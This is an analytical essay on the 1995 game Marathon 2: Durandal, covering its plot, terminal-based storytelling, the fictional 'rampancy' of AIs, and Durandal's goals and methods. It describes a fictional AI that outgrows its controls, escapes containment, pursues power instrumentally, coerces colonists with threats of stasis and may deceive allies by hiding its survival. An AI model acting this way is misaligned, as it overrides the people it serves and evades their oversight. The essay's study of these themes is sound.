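# Marathon 2: Durandal, a 1995 game about an AI that recruits the player for its own ends

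## The game, its plot and how the story is told

*Marathon 2: Durandal* is a science-fiction first-person shooter, a game of mostly combat seen through the main character's eyes. Bungie, then a Chicago company, released it for the Apple Macintosh on 24 November 1995. It is the second game in a trilogy, between *Marathon* (December 1994) and *Marathon Infinity* (1996). The player controls an unnamed, silent security officer who takes orders from Durandal, an artificial intelligence that once ran doors and other routine functions on a human colony ship and now commands a captured alien vessel. The player reads nearly all of the story as text on computer screens inside the game.

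Bungie brought the game to Windows in September 1996, released its source code around the turn of 2000, and made the whole trilogy free in 2005. Freeverse adapted the game for the Xbox 360 in August 2007. Volunteers keep the original running on current computers with an engine called Aleph One, and it reached Steam in July 2024. The *Marathon* that Bungie released in March 2026 is a separate multiplayer game set in the same fictional world.

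Bungie's *Marathon 2 Manual* (1995) credits the story to Greg Kirkpatrick and Jason Jones. A separate credit for "Scenario Design" adds Doug Zartman and Alexander Seropian. The best record of the game's text is *Marathon's Story*, a fan site where Hamish Sinclair (1995) has collected and annotated the trilogy's messages since the autumn the game came out. Tim Kolar decoded the text, and each transcript page covers one chapter and is named after that chapter's first level. The site also lists a design credit for every level, including Kirkpatrick for the first, Jones for the second and Zartman for the seventh. These credits identify who laid out the rooms, and are easily mistaken for writing credits for the text on the screens in them.

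There is little evidence of who wrote individual messages. A note in the transcript *This Side Toward Enemy* (2003) names Jones as the writer of one garbled monologue in level 22. In the last level's screen of staff farewells, which appears in *Fatum Iustum Stultorum* (2003), Jones apologises "for being Blake", one of the characters who write to the player. Jones probably means having written Blake's lines, but doesn't say so explicitly. For most of the other messages, the joint story credit is the best available evidence of authorship.

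### What the first game leaves behind

The *Marathon* is a colony ship built from Deimos, a moon of Mars. In the first game it is orbiting the human colony at Tau Ceti, with three AIs aboard: Leela, Tycho and Durandal. The Pfhor, three-eyed alien slavers who rule an empire, attack without warning and wreck Tycho at the outset. Leela organises the defence and sends the security officer from one emergency to the next, until the Pfhor's slaves, a part-flesh, part-machine people called the S'pht, overwhelm Leela too. Durandal, by now rampant (the series' word for an AI outgrowing its constraints), starts giving the orders. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Marathon Trilogy*, the turning point comes when the Pfhor that controls the slaves is killed and they revolt. Durandal moves into the Pfhor ship and leaves with the freed S'pht and the security officer.

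Players of the sequel learn what happened to everyone else only piece by piece. In the transcript *Waterloo Waterpark* (2002), Durandal reports that the Pfhor came back three months later and sacked the colony. S'pht slaves had meanwhile repaired Tycho, which defected to the Pfhor. In *What About Bob?* (2002), Durandal passes on a message from Tycho that the Pfhor have dismantled Leela and shipped the parts to their homeworld for study.

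### The plot of Marathon 2

Seventeen years after Tau Ceti, Durandal wakes the player from stasis and teleports them down to Lh'owon, the ruined desert homeworld of the S'pht, near the centre of the galaxy. The Pfhor enslaved the S'pht there a thousand years before. Durandal is already bombarding the Pfhor garrison from orbit. The stated purpose is to find "a weapon or piece of knowledge" to use against the Pfhor. By the third level, this has become a search for the S'pht'Kr, a lost eleventh clan that, according to S'pht legend, left Lh'owon before the conquest.

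The first part of the plot is the fight against the Pfhor garrison. Durandal thaws human colonists the Pfhor had stored aboard the captured ship and sends them into battle under their leader, Robert Blake. The player floods the Pfhor's main power station with lava and later plants a virus that turns their defence drones against them. At the end of *Ex Cathedra* (2003), the player gets into a Pfhor computer, but Durandal finds nothing in it about the eleventh clan.

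The search moves to the Citadel of Antiquity, where the last free S'pht died. In *Eat It, Vid Boi!* the player climbs the Citadel's tower and then descends through the bunkers beneath it, while a Pfhor fleet of thirteen warships closes in with Tycho's help. Durandal fights the fleet with one ship and loses. The crippled ship comes down on a moon, and the player holds off boarding parties while Durandal teleports the humans and S'pht to the planet. Durandal then asks the player to destroy its core logic centres so that the Pfhor cannot make a mockery of it as they did of Leela. The Pfhor capture the player.

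Nearly a month later, Blake's people break the player out. They are holding out almost a mile underground, where an ancient S'pht virus kills any Pfhor who follow. Durandal's last instructions to them were to wake a dormant S'pht AI he had named Thoth, which Blake believes can reach the lost clan. The player activates Thoth piece by piece, stopping once to hunt down exploding Pfhor androids that look human and have got into the base.

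Thoth directs the player in the next chapter, "Simulacrums". According to *Tour of Duty* (Martin, 2013), a level-by-level account on a fan forum, Thoth sends the player back to defend the humans' base against Pfhor and more androids. The player then reaches two towers, each with a switch at the top. Martin takes these to be the machine that recalls the S'pht'Kr, and Fandom's *Simulacrums (Chapter)*, a page on a fan wiki, gives the same explanation. Thoth then puts the player aboard the *Hfarl*, a Pfhor refuelling ship, without explaining why. The player has to work out that the switches there release the ship's docking clamps and, Martin guesses, fill its tanks.

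Durandal then returns, having escaped from its containment unit and seized the largest Pfhor battleship in the system. The S'pht'Kr have also arrived, enraged at what the Pfhor did to their kin, and together with Durandal they defeat the Pfhor fleet. Tycho's ship crashes into a moon, and Blake's people leave in a captured refuelling ship. The Pfhor call off their invasion of Earth, but they have a device for putting down slave revolts that makes a star explode. In the final messages, Durandal says Lh'owon has only hours left and orders everyone to leave.

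### Terminals

The game calls its computer screens terminals. The player walks up to one and presses a key, and text appears, sometimes beside a map or a picture. Bungie says in the manual that players can "communicate with Durandal" this way, but the only options at the foot of each page are to scroll and to acknowledge. Players can't ask Durandal a question or turn down a mission. The security officer has a voice in the manual's prologue, and complains there that Durandal mostly ignored the questions put to it. In the game, the officer only reads, does the job and returns to a terminal, which teleports them to the next place.

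The fighting continues while the player reads a terminal, and any injury closes the screen. Martin describes a terminal in level 23 that stands in a pool of lava, so the player burns while reading and has to keep reopening it.

Many terminals hold two messages, one for before the player has done the task and one for after. In the first Citadel level, a single switch changes the text on all four terminals. A player who then returns to an earlier one finds a message from Durandal in capital letters, ordering them into the tower and threatening to teleport them into space. Bungie also wrote messages for people who cheat their way through a locked door ("Quit cheating and play for real!"). These messages make it seem that somebody is watching the player. The manual keeps up the pretence. Its chapter on weapons is presented as a download from Durandal's memory, with a remark that a "primitive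 mind" could never grasp how the shotgun loads.

One message of under a hundred words, in the level *What About Bob?*, is typical of how the game tells its story. The player has just broken the safety controls in the Pfhor power station and escaped the lava. Durandal opens with "Sorry about the lava bath" and explains that the flood has buried the station. He jokes that Hlford, whose name heads the garrison's directives, "will be taking cold showers until he gets that fixed", then orders the player to help Blake's men kill the Pfhor who got away. Almost as an afterthought, he introduces Blake, one of the game's main characters, as the colonists' "populist leader" and adds that he and the player never met on Tau Ceti.

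When the player returns after completing the job, they learn some of the history of Durandal's ship. The Pfhor named it after their goddess of lightning and passion, and the S'pht renamed it "Freedom and Vengeance". Durandal calls it Boomer, an offhand remark that gives an early hint that it is less solemn than the people it leads.

The story is told in such small pieces that players can easily lose track of it. Sinclair calls it a jigsaw in which past and present are mixed up and some terminals are hard to find. Martin, an experienced player, did not connect the *Hfarl* with the ship in which Blake's people escape until about twelve hours before writing about that level, eighteen years after the game came out.

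### Whose word to take

The writers of these messages are at war with one another. Durandal writes the most and nearly always wants the player to do something. Tycho writes to frighten the player into giving up. Blake wants to get his people home. The S'pht left records on Lh'owon before and during the Pfhor conquest, and F'tha, a living S'pht slave, leaves the player a plea to find the lost clan. The Pfhor write only to each other. Thoth is the hardest to follow because it speaks in metaphors and the software translates it less well than the other aliens, according to Fandom's *Marathon 1 terminal*.

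No narrator settles who is right. In the transcript *If I Had a Rocket Launcher, I'd Make Somebody Pay* (2003), Durandal sends the player a message during the battle for the ship, warning between lines of scrambled computer code that Tycho is infiltrating it. Durandal adds, "Don't believe everything you read," which also applies to Durandal's own messages.

Some of the testimony is more reliable than the rest. The Pfhor do not expect a human to read their paperwork, so they have no reason to slant it for one. In a memo in the first level, they complain that bombardment from "our (?captured) ship" has broken the water purification system, which supports Durandal's boast about the bombing. (The question mark is the translator's. Alien messages often include such guesses, so the player sometimes has to judge the translation too.) The old S'pht records are useful in the same way. In level 3 Durandal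 still calls the eleventh clan a myth, but on other screens in that level people who call themselves S'pht'Kr write that they will soon leave Lh'owon and don't know how. So the clan did exist, whatever happened to it later.

Blake seems honest, but he knows little at first hand. He wrongly reports Durandal's destruction as fact. He also believes that Thoth is the only link to the lost clan, but this doesn't independently support Durandal's theory, because Blake says Durandal convinced him and the others of it.

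Durandal's statements don't always match the game's manual. In the opening level it says it found Lh'owon sixteen hours ago, but in the manual's prologue the stolen ship has been lurking in the system for days. The writers may well have made a mistake, but Durandal could also be misleading the player, and nothing in the game shows which explanation is right.

Tycho is an unreliable source, but it can't simply be ignored. It claims complete control of the ship's network, yet on another screen in the same level Durandal is still getting messages through. Later it offers the player amnesty, then a few lines further down promises that things will go "very badly". But its figure of 24,000 dead at Tau Ceti is probably sound, because its enemy Durandal gives the same number. Tycho also writes a long explanation of what Durandal was really after on Lh'owon, which it says it dragged out of Durandal's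 "ruined mind". The same message begins by celebrating Durandal's destruction, which had not happened.

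## How Durandal came to have goals of its own, and what they are

Tycho's explanation is hard to judge without knowing about rampancy, the condition that gave Durandal aims of its own. The first game describes rampancy on a terminal in the level "Defend THIS!", which Marathon's Story Page transcribes. The terminal shows an extract from *Life and Death of Intelligence*, an invented book by James B. Miller, dated 2320. According to Miller, a rampant AI shows "a steady progression towards greater intellectual activity" and becomes more destructive over time. It passes through Melancholia, Anger and Jealousy, stages that vary in length and are named after the AI's main emotion in each. Miller doesn't know whether the destructive impulses come from the growth of the AI's psyche or are just a side effect of its increased thinking.

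Miller thinks a rampant AI needs a network the size of a planet's to grow and that confinement in a laboratory kills it, which is why nobody has managed to study one under controlled conditions. Miller also reports, as an early finding of the field, that harassment and threats speed up this growth, but gives no mechanism. The practical lesson is to hit a rampant AI with "one mighty attack", because a series of small ones only makes it dangerous sooner.

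Miller's main example is Traxus IV, an AI on Mars. By the time anyone noticed its rampancy in 2206, it had infiltrated five other AIs. The Martians had to shut down their whole planetary network to stop it, and took two more years to repair the damage. Marathon Wiki's *Rampancy* dates the crash to 2204 and says Traxus itself shut down the network, but the terminal contradicts both claims.

The wiki also lists metastability as a theoretical fourth stage and cites the same terminal, but Miller never uses the word. The extract mentions only a "stable Rampant AI", the "Holy Grail" of the field, which nobody had come close to producing in 250 years. In physics, a metastable state withstands small disturbances but not large ones, so the term implies less than full stability.

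Near the end of *Marathon 2*, in *Fatum Iustum Stultorum*, Durandal jokes after Tycho's ship has crashed that there can't be "too many meta-stable personality constructs gallivanting about the universe". The plural seems to include Durandal. But in level 5 it had admitted that its feelings and thoughts "constantly migrate to binary opposites", which doesn't sound very stable. Durandal may have become more stable in between, but its own joke in a victory message is weak evidence of that, and it may just be boasting.

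### What caused Durandal's rampancy

Durandal gives two short accounts of how it became rampant. In the first game, it writes, "Bypassing my thought control circuitry made me Rampant" (*Fire! Fire! Fire! Fire! Fire!* transcript, 2003), but it doesn't say who bypassed the circuitry. In the sequel, it credits humans with a "chance discovery that made my rampancy possible" (*What About Bob?*). The accounts are compatible, since people could have discovered by chance a way around the controls, which either a person or Durandal then used.

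Many players prefer a fuller story in which the culprit is Bernhard Strauss, the *Marathon*'s first science director. *Bernhard Strauss*, on Marathon's Story Page, collects the evidence. Most importantly, Tycho warns in a garbled message early in the first game that Durandal "has been rampant for years", and that somebody called "Bernard St~~~" knew how to delay the second stage and used this to control Durandal. Tycho was badly damaged but had not yet joined the Pfhor, so it had less reason to lie than it did later. It also taunts Durandal about "Strauss' abuse" and a "shame on Mars". Leela finds that someone deleted Durandal's records from before the launch, and Durandal vows that humanity will never again "purge" it.

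A contributor to the site who signs as Nicolas built a theory from these pieces. In it, Strauss wanted Miller's Holy Grail and tormented Durandal on Mars because harassment speeds up rampancy. Strauss then wiped the results to avoid spending a three-hundred-year voyage asleep in the care of a rampant AI, and repeated the experiment at Tau Ceti, using the *Marathon*, a ship made from a moon, in place of a planet's network. The ship had been there for twenty-one years when the Pfhor attacked, which would have left plenty of time.

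In *Ex Cathedra*, level 8 of *Marathon 2*, Durandal recalls that Strauss "would have crushed me if he'd known of my growth". That is odd if Strauss was growing a rampant AI on purpose, and Sinclair concludes that nobody can substantiate the claim that he was. Nicolas answers that Durandal could have hidden how far it had grown. That's possible, but the second experiment is conjecture, and "chance discovery" is a strange name for a research programme. Strauss probably did know about an early stage of the rampancy, held it back and treated Durandal badly. That doesn't show he caused it, and Fandom's *Durandal's face?* goes too far in treating "Strauss' experiment to find stable rampancy" as an established event.

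Another contributor, Peter Koetters, noticed that a real Bernard Strauss taught genetics and researched mutation and cancer at the University of Chicago, where Bungie's founders studied. The name may well be a private joke. Koetters reads rampancy as a model of a tumour, since both escape the normal controls on growth, move through stages and consume their host. But the comparison doesn't account for the AI getting cleverer, which is an important feature of rampancy.

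### The goals in the order they appear

Durandal and Tycho between them offer several accounts of what Durandal wants. A player who begins with *Marathon 2* meets them in this order:

| Level | Stated aim | Who states it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find "a weapon or piece of knowledge" to stop the Pfhor | Durandal |
| 2 | Freedom, as the reason for luring the Pfhor to Tau Ceti | Durandal |
| 3 | Find the lost clan, so that the S'pht rebellion can succeed | Durandal |
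| 5 | Save humanity, out of "some strange loyalty" | Durandal |
| 16 | Find the lost clan, in order to escape the end of the universe | Tycho |

In the first nine levels, Durandal never mentions the end of the universe. It gives a hint in level 2 of *Waterloo Waterpark*, telling the player, "Our means are the same, though we pursue different ends," but it doesn't explain what its own ends are.

Players of the first game already had a good idea of Durandal's goals. In its thirteenth level, Durandal quotes Darwin on the struggle for existence and complains that its makers kept it out of that struggle by building it as a tool. It then says that the power to create brings anyone closest to God, that creation takes time, and that only the "closure of the universe" limits how much time Durandal has, before ending the message with "Escape will make me God."

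This makes it hard to treat freedom and escape as rival motives. Durandal calls the closure of the universe the only limit to its freedom, so escaping would remove that limit and give it unlimited time to create things. Freedom is the better candidate for a final goal, meaning something Durandal wants for its own sake. Durandal needs to escape to stay free because it expects to live for fifteen billion years.

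Freedom also gave Durandal room to grow in the short run. Leela had warned that the *Marathon*'s network couldn't sustain a rampant AI for long. Nicolas points out that the Pfhor scout ship was even smaller, which makes it an odd refuge. The explanation may be that, as Tycho remarks, the captured ship gave Durandal access to the Pfhor's faster-than-light network, and through it, perhaps, to computers across an empire.

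### Closure is not heat death

Durandal is trying to escape the collapse of the universe, though players often describe the threat as heat death. Durandal lists three possibilities: the universe expands for ever, settles into permanent stability, or collapses upon itself. It says the data point to collapse. In the simplest cosmological models, if the density of matter is above a certain level, gravity eventually stops the expansion and pulls everything back together. Heat death happens in a universe that keeps expanding, as energy spreads out until nothing more can happen.

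Two levels after the "God" message, Durandal sends a cheerleader's chant that spells its name. The message ends with a countdown of 15.193792102158 billion years "until the universe closes", a figure specified to within about nine hours.

Observations of distant supernovae in 1998 showed that the universe's expansion is speeding up, and most cosmologists now expect it to continue indefinitely. Measurements published in 2024 and 2025 hint that dark energy, the name for whatever drives the acceleration, may be weakening, so a collapse is not completely ruled out.

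How the universe ends matters for Durandal's plan. An AI facing heat death could survive longer by storing energy and thinking slowly, but a collapsing universe would leave nowhere to store it. Durandal could then survive only by leaving the universe, which would require some extraordinary means of travel.

### From escape down to an army

Tycho's message in *If I Had a Rocket Launcher, I'd Make Somebody Pay* connects this ambition to Lh'owon. The Jjaro, a race that vanished millions of years ago, left outposts on the moons of many habitable worlds. The Pfhor plundered most of their technology from these outposts. After one of their scientists implanted a Jjaro device in a slave creature and set off the worst slave revolt in their history, the Pfhor destroyed every known trace of the Jjaro technology they couldn't use. Their records still showed that the Jjaro could move planets between solar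 systems.

Durandal connected this to the last line of the S'pht myth about the lost clan, in which a moon vanished "with a technology that folded space". Durandal guessed that the clan, the S'pht'Kr, had found a Jjaro outpost on the moon and used it to leave. If so, they might still have the knowledge the Pfhor had tried to erase.

Durandal's S'pht believed there was a way to contact the lost clan somewhere on Lh'owon. Durandal needed a ship to reach the planet and soldiers to fight its Pfhor garrison during the search. Contacting the clan and getting the ship and soldiers are instrumental goals, which Durandal wants because they serve the larger goal of outliving the universe. A player who breaks a circuit panel in level 4 is indirectly helping Durandal do that.

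All this depends heavily on the word of Tycho, who hates Durandal and calls the journey "ridiculous". Tycho claims to have dragged the information out of Durandal's mind, which is suspicious because one level later it announces that it is still downloading Durandal's core. Tycho may have read some of it earlier while infiltrating the ship, or known Durandal well enough to work it out. Durandal suspected from the start that Tycho had told the Pfhor about its plans, because the Pfhor had been waiting on Lh'owon for nearly fifteen years.

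The motive is still believable, because Durandal had announced it in the first game, long before Tycho had any reason to embarrass it in front of the player. Tycho adds that Durandal is pursuing this aim through the Jjaro and the lost clan, the S'pht'Kr. This partly holds up, since the S'pht'Kr do arrive in the end and Durandal was right to look for them. But their arrival doesn't show that anyone can escape a collapsing universe. Tycho claims to have proved that escape is impossible but doesn't give the proof.

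AI researchers later developed a general version of this pattern. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom named this idea instrumental convergence in 2012. Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) found some truth in the idea but concluded that it may predict little about an AI whose final goals are unknown.

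### Is freeing the S'pht only a means?

Durandal tells the player that the S'pht rebellion "will certainly fail" without the lost clan, which makes the search for the clan sound like a service to the S'pht. If Tycho is right, Durandal is mainly using the rebellion to reach the clan.

The order of events complicates both versions. By Tycho's account, Durandal was already trying to win over the S'pht when they first boarded the *Marathon*, and it stirred up their longing for the eleventh clan at that time. It connected the myth with the Jjaro only after capturing the Pfhor ship. So it can't have started freeing the S'pht to reach Jjaro technology, and at first it needed them to help take the ship. They became useful again, for a different reason, after it read the Pfhor records.

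Durandal gives little help when it has nothing to gain. It tries to evacuate the S'pht and the humans from its crippled ship, but it still needs people on the planet to find the clan. Freed slaves join the rebellion after the final battle, which gives it more troops. When the S'pht want to call the captured battleship "Vengeance of K'lia", Durandal names it *Rozinante* instead and comments, "Whatever." It may be fond of the S'pht, whom it calls "my S'pht", but its own goals are enough to explain its recorded behaviour.

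Durandal's motives may not matter much to the S'pht. F'tha, the slave who writes to the player in level 5, thinks freedom will "mean nothing without royalty", meaning the lost clan. F'tha accepts that the player will kill individual S'pht if this frees the S'pht as a whole. Durandal and F'tha want the same clan found for different reasons, and they can cooperate without agreeing on anything else.

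Stopping the Pfhor is also useful to Durandal, because they hold the planet it wants to search and would dismantle Durandal if they could. But Durandal goes further than it needs to. Once the Pfhor are retreating and the S'pht have stopped fighting, it sends the player to attack a stranded armour unit for the sake of "embarrassing" it. It also burns an epitaph for Tycho into a moon in letters three hundred metres high. Neither act helps Durandal escape, and it seems simply to enjoy humiliating its enemies.

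Durandal's motives for helping humanity are the hardest to explain. It finds humans "slow, stupid, and irritating", yet says it warned Earth of the coming invasion and stayed long enough to teach people how to build faster-than-light missiles. The search for the lost clan didn't obviously require this. But a better-armed Earth could have drawn Pfhor ships away from Durandal, and Durandal is the only witness to the visit. It also seems unsure of its own reasons. It suggests that it wants to save humans because it feels "comfortable manipulating" them, then cuts itself off with "Enough" and gives the player a mission.

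### What later games made of rampancy

Bungie carried the idea into *Halo*, its more famous series, where rampancy became mainly a problem of old age. According to Halopedia, the most advanced human AIs there live for about seven years, and the law requires people to destroy them near the end of that time because of the danger. Rampancy can start earlier if an AI that is isolated or has too much time to think becomes depressed about its limits and short life. This resembles Miller's Melancholia, but rampancy in *Halo* is mostly decline rather than growth, and it usually ends an AI's career instead of starting it, as it did for Durandal.

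Marathon's Story Page (2022) quotes Paul Russel, a former Bungie artist who worked on the first *Halo*, as saying that the team originally set that game in the *Marathon* universe. Russel recalled a plan to reveal that Cortana, the AI who accompanies *Halo*'s hero, had Durandal's base code. This is one person's memory of an idea that Bungie dropped. A smaller link to *Marathon* survives in Traxus Heavy Industries, a company that appears in most *Halo* games from *Halo 3* onwards.

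In the 2026 *Marathon*, companies use rampancy as a reason to replace last year's AI and as a scapegoat when something goes wrong. This comes from an in-game text that Rose describes in *Ante Up*, according to which it is "easier to unplug, purge, and rebrand" than to punish people. In another in-game document, which Marathon Wiki's *Diagnostic Anaylsis* reproduces, a company called CyberAcme dismisses rampancy as an outdated model of how AIs decline. CyberAcme's name also appears at the top of the terminals in the 1990s games, so the company may have an interest in playing down the old diagnosis.

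These companies speak to players through friendly AI voices, which The Star's *The anomaly of humanity as AI grows inevitable* (2026) contrasts with the "big narcissistic personalities" of older science fiction. Durandal, who fits that description well, is also in the new game, as its creative director, Julia Nardin, confirmed to Ruiz (2026) in *Bungie explains Marathon's 'graphic retro futurism' aesthetic*. PC Gamer's *Players have rallied together to solve the first stage* reported that before the map set aboard the old colony ship opened, players who switched on terminals in the right order heard audio messages from Durandal. Durandal left in the Pfhor vessel at the end of the first game, but players who board the colony ship find the AI in control of it and still promising that escape will make it God.

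## How Durandal gets the player and the colonists to serve

The humans who fight for Durandal on Lh'owon all spent seventeen years frozen aboard its ship, and none of them had agreed to go there. After waking them, it uses force, threats, flattery, silence and some quite good arguments to keep them fighting. Philosophers' distinctions between these methods help in judging how much say the humans had.

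### Coercion, deception and manipulation

Most modern accounts of coercion go back to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. Anderson (2010) explains in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* that philosophers in this tradition identify coercion with using threats to pressure somebody's will. A threat is a proposal to make people worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Telling the two apart requires a baseline, which is the situation the person would be in without the proposal. For Nozick, a threat becomes coercion only if the person gives in at least partly because of it.

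Anderson thinks this neglects the power that makes threats work. A jailer can control someone locked in a cell without threatening them. Anderson therefore starts from the coercer's ability to use force and stop people from acting.

Deception means deliberately creating or maintaining a false belief in someone else. Lying is the obvious way to do it, but silence also counts if it is meant to keep the other person mistaken. Withholding information for some other reason isn't deception.

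*Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) separates manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) include charming people, making them feel guilty and exaggerating the drawbacks of refusing. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator considers ill-suited to that person's situation. If I frighten you about a danger I believe in, I'm not manipulating you, but I am if I made the danger up. On this definition, deception is a form of manipulation that works on beliefs.

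### Taking the officer and keeping control

Bungie cut its plainest account of the abduction before release. *M2 preview*, on Marathon's Story Page, preserves the messages from a September 1995 preview version, in which Durandal says it teleported the officer straight into a stasis chamber just before leaving Tau Ceti. Durandal adds, "you'll thank me later when you hear what happened to the colony." In the finished game, Durandal opens by saying it has woken the officer because "I need some work done", and puts off explanations. In the manual's prologue, the officer, who had expected to stay on Tau Ceti as a hero, complains that "nobody asked me what I wanted".

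Durandal simply used force on the officer. Anderson's approach covers this better than Nozick's, under which it isn't coercion because Durandal made no proposal and the officer had no chance to give in. Durandal's excuse has some merit, since the Pfhor did destroy the colony three months later. That would justify taking the officer off the planet, but not keeping the officer frozen for seventeen years.

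Durandal also controls the officer's movements and equipment on Lh'owon. Durandal's S'pht have taken apart the officer's best weapons to copy them, and in the level 2 transcript on Marathon's Story Page, Durandal admits that the replacements are "inadequate substitutes". The officer can enter or leave most places only when Durandal teleports them. In level 9, a message ending "I still won't let you leave" appears if the player cheats through a locked door.

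With this much power, Durandal hardly needs to threaten the officer. Its threat to teleport them into space appears only if the player turns back from the open Citadel tower. Durandal writes that it may decide "you're not all that special after all". It could presumably carry out the threat, since Tycho tries to drop a ship's captain into space in *Marathon Infinity*, but Durandal never does. Players who go straight into the tower never read the threat, so by Nozick's test Durandal hasn't coerced them.

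Players who dawdle even get a small reward, because another terminal now has an extra piece of S'pht history about how the marshes dried up after the moon K'lia left. A coding mistake turned part of that message blue, and Marathon's Story Page suggests that nobody testing the game walked back far enough to notice.

### Praise, arguments and late explanations

The threat appeals to the officer's pride, which Durandal has already been flattering. "What fun to watch you work," it writes in level 8, according to the transcript on Marathon's Story Page, before boasting that Strauss "never dreamed of using you the way that I do". This is a strange compliment, but it may be sincere. The officer is exceptional, and Durandal sends them alone into the Pfhor power station because nobody else would survive the fall. If Durandal believes what it says, the praise isn't manipulation by Noggle's definition,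 even if it is useful.

Durandal also tries to persuade the officer. In level 2, it guesses that the officer may think it is only looking out for itself. It confesses its part in the fall of Tau Ceti and argues that a war on Lh'owon will distract the Pfhor from Earth and "the humans you care so much for". This gives the officer a real reason to fight, and the Pfhor do eventually call off their invasion. But Durandal leaves out what it wants for itself, so the officer can't tell what else the fighting is for.

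The flooding of the power station in level 4 shows how Durandal handles facts. In the preview, Durandal tells the officer to destroy two circuit panels, then adds, "Oh, did I leave that part out?" and explains that lava will pour in from the surface. Bungie cut this warning from the finished game, where Durandal warns only that the officer will "want to leave in a hurry", then explains and apologises afterwards. The change makes Durandal less open, but it still isn't deceiving anyone, because it says that one panel powers the pumps "which prevent the basement from flooding", and an attentive player can guess what will happen.

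SF Encyclopedia describes Durandal as "forever unwilling to reveal what it knows or plans", which is too strong. Durandal explains quite a lot, though often only after the officer has finished the job, so information serves as a kind of reward. The terminals with two messages add to this pattern, because the second message often contains the background.

### The colonists' bargain

Durandal makes its most explicit proposal to the colonists whom the Pfhor had frozen for slavery. It left them in stasis when it captured the ship, partly because it "realized they might become useful". At the start of level 4, it reports that it has been waking them and asking for volunteers. Those who help will control their "own destiny", and those who refuse face "indefinite return to the unreliable Pfhor stasis chambers". Durandal says that few are refusing.

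The colonists were on their way to a life of forced labour as slaves of the Pfhor. Against that baseline, Durandal is making them an offer, because he proposes something better in return for their help. If the baseline is freedom, he is threatening them, because anyone who refuses loses their freedom and perhaps their life.

Nozick discusses a similar case, in which a man who beats his slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the man ought to treat the slave. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat. The colonists would presumably prefer to be free, so Durandal's proposal is also a threat.

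This answer requires a view about what people are owed, and some philosophers don't want the definition of coercion to depend on that. In *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), David Zimmerman instead asks whether the person making the proposal is keeping the other from a better situation. If a factory owner kidnaps a worker, leaves them on an island and then offers them a bad job there, Zimmerman would call the offer coercive. A different owner who makes the same offer, but had nothing to do with the kidnapping, is only exploiting the worker's bad luck.

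Durandal looks a little like the second factory owner, because the Pfhor captured the colonists. But the Pfhor lost control of them seventeen years before the bargain, and since then Durandal alone has decided whether they sleep or wake. It had a good reason not to put them back on Tau Ceti, where they would have died, but it had less excuse later. The words "even stayed long enough" in the level 5 transcript on Marathon's Story Page suggest that Durandal went in person to warn Earth. If so, the colonists were presumably aboard, and it could have let them off. Instead, it took them to a war near the centre of the galaxy.

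The story therefore supports freedom as the baseline, which makes the bargain a threat. This holds even though Durandal couldn't send anyone home by the time it made the proposal. Earth was thousands of light-years away, and Durandal needed its only ship for the fighting. It also complains that the ship is too crowded to manage in battle. But the colonists had no better choice because of where Durandal had taken them, and it didn't need to freeze people again for saying no.

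I doubt that Durandal was exaggerating the danger of the chambers, even though it kept its best fighter in one for seventeen years. In *Infinity*, Tycho tells the officer that "not all of you survived" being put into the Pfhor's slave tanks.

"Few are refusing" implies that some people refused. Durandal doesn't say what became of them, but the game's closing text, reproduced in *The Final Screen* (1995) on Marathon's Story Page, describes Blake and his men as the colony's only human survivors. Anyone who went back into stasis must have died, probably when the Pfhor took the ship.

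Many of those who accepted died too. Durandal says its first ground attack failed because "Bobs aren't fireproof" ("Bobs" is the series' nickname for ordinary crew and colonists). According to the preview, Durandal sent fifty of them. After Durandal's apparent death, Blake writes that his people are "in control of our own destinies again", as Durandal had promised them in return for fighting.

### A useful death

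Durandal's apparent death is the best test of whether it deceives the people who serve it. In level 16, it asks the officer to destroy its core and adds, "Tycho thinks he has destroyed me." In level 17, according to the transcript on Marathon's Story Page, Durandal writes "Finish me" and sends the officer to find Blake, while Tycho announces on another screen that it is downloading Durandal into a containment unit. Ten levels later, Durandal confirms that the Pfhor deactivated and downloaded it, and says it escaped and took over the ship that held it. It calls its absence "convenient", because Thoth "might not have been so helpful had he known I still lived".

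Durandal may have planned all this. It expected to lose the battle in orbit and told the officer beforehand that the humans could hold out for a long time without it. It also left Blake instructions for waking Thoth. It had identified the battleship *Khfiva* as the enemy flagship, under an admiral it probably couldn't beat, and it later returns in that ship. It may have let the Pfhor carry it aboard because it couldn't take the ship by force.

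Durandal's order to destroy its core is hard to fit into this plan, because obeying it might have left nothing to carry aboard. Durandal could have meant to deceive Tycho, but a message saying that Tycho is wrong is a poor way to do that. A simpler explanation is that Durandal feared ending up like Leela, whom the Pfhor took apart. Leaving instructions also made sense if Durandal expected to lose. People also usually call something "convenient" when it happens by luck.

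Even if Durandal didn't plan its capture, it might have deceived its allies afterwards by staying quiet. They thought it was dead, though it never told them so in its surviving messages. In level 21, while the officer is still waking Thoth, an unsigned message warns that Thoth cares about balance rather than one side winning. The message, transcribed on Marathon's Story Page, ends with "I will return." Durandal probably sent it, since it fits Durandal's later remark about Thoth. If so, Durandal could already reach the officer but let Blake and Thoth keep believing it was dead, apparently so that Thoth would help.

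But the message has no signature, and Durandal never says when it escaped. If Durandal escaped only after Thoth had done its work, it deceived nobody and just benefited from their mistake. The messages show that Durandal survived and was pleased with how its absence had turned out, but not that it arranged the capture or hid on purpose. Durandal says it will have to explain about Thoth "later when we have more time", but the game ends one level later without an explanation. It had put off explanations in much the same way when it first woke the officer.

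### Why the officer never refuses

In the manual, Bungie (1995) calls the player Durandal's "willing minion" and says that "the root of your loyalty is a mystery". But the officer in the prologue sounds more resigned than willing or loyal. After learning that there are fifteen minutes to get ready for a fight, the officer decides to "figure things out as I go along".

The simplest explanation is that shooters worked this way. A level ended when the player had done the job, so the story needed someone to give orders and an officer to carry them out. Letting players refuse would have meant writing another story and building more levels for it. A player who won't work for Durandal can only stop playing, whereas the 2026 *Marathon* gives its players more choice. Bullet Points Monthly (2026) urges them to turn down the missions and free equipment of the game's corporations, and says, "You can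 refuse to do what they expect you to do."

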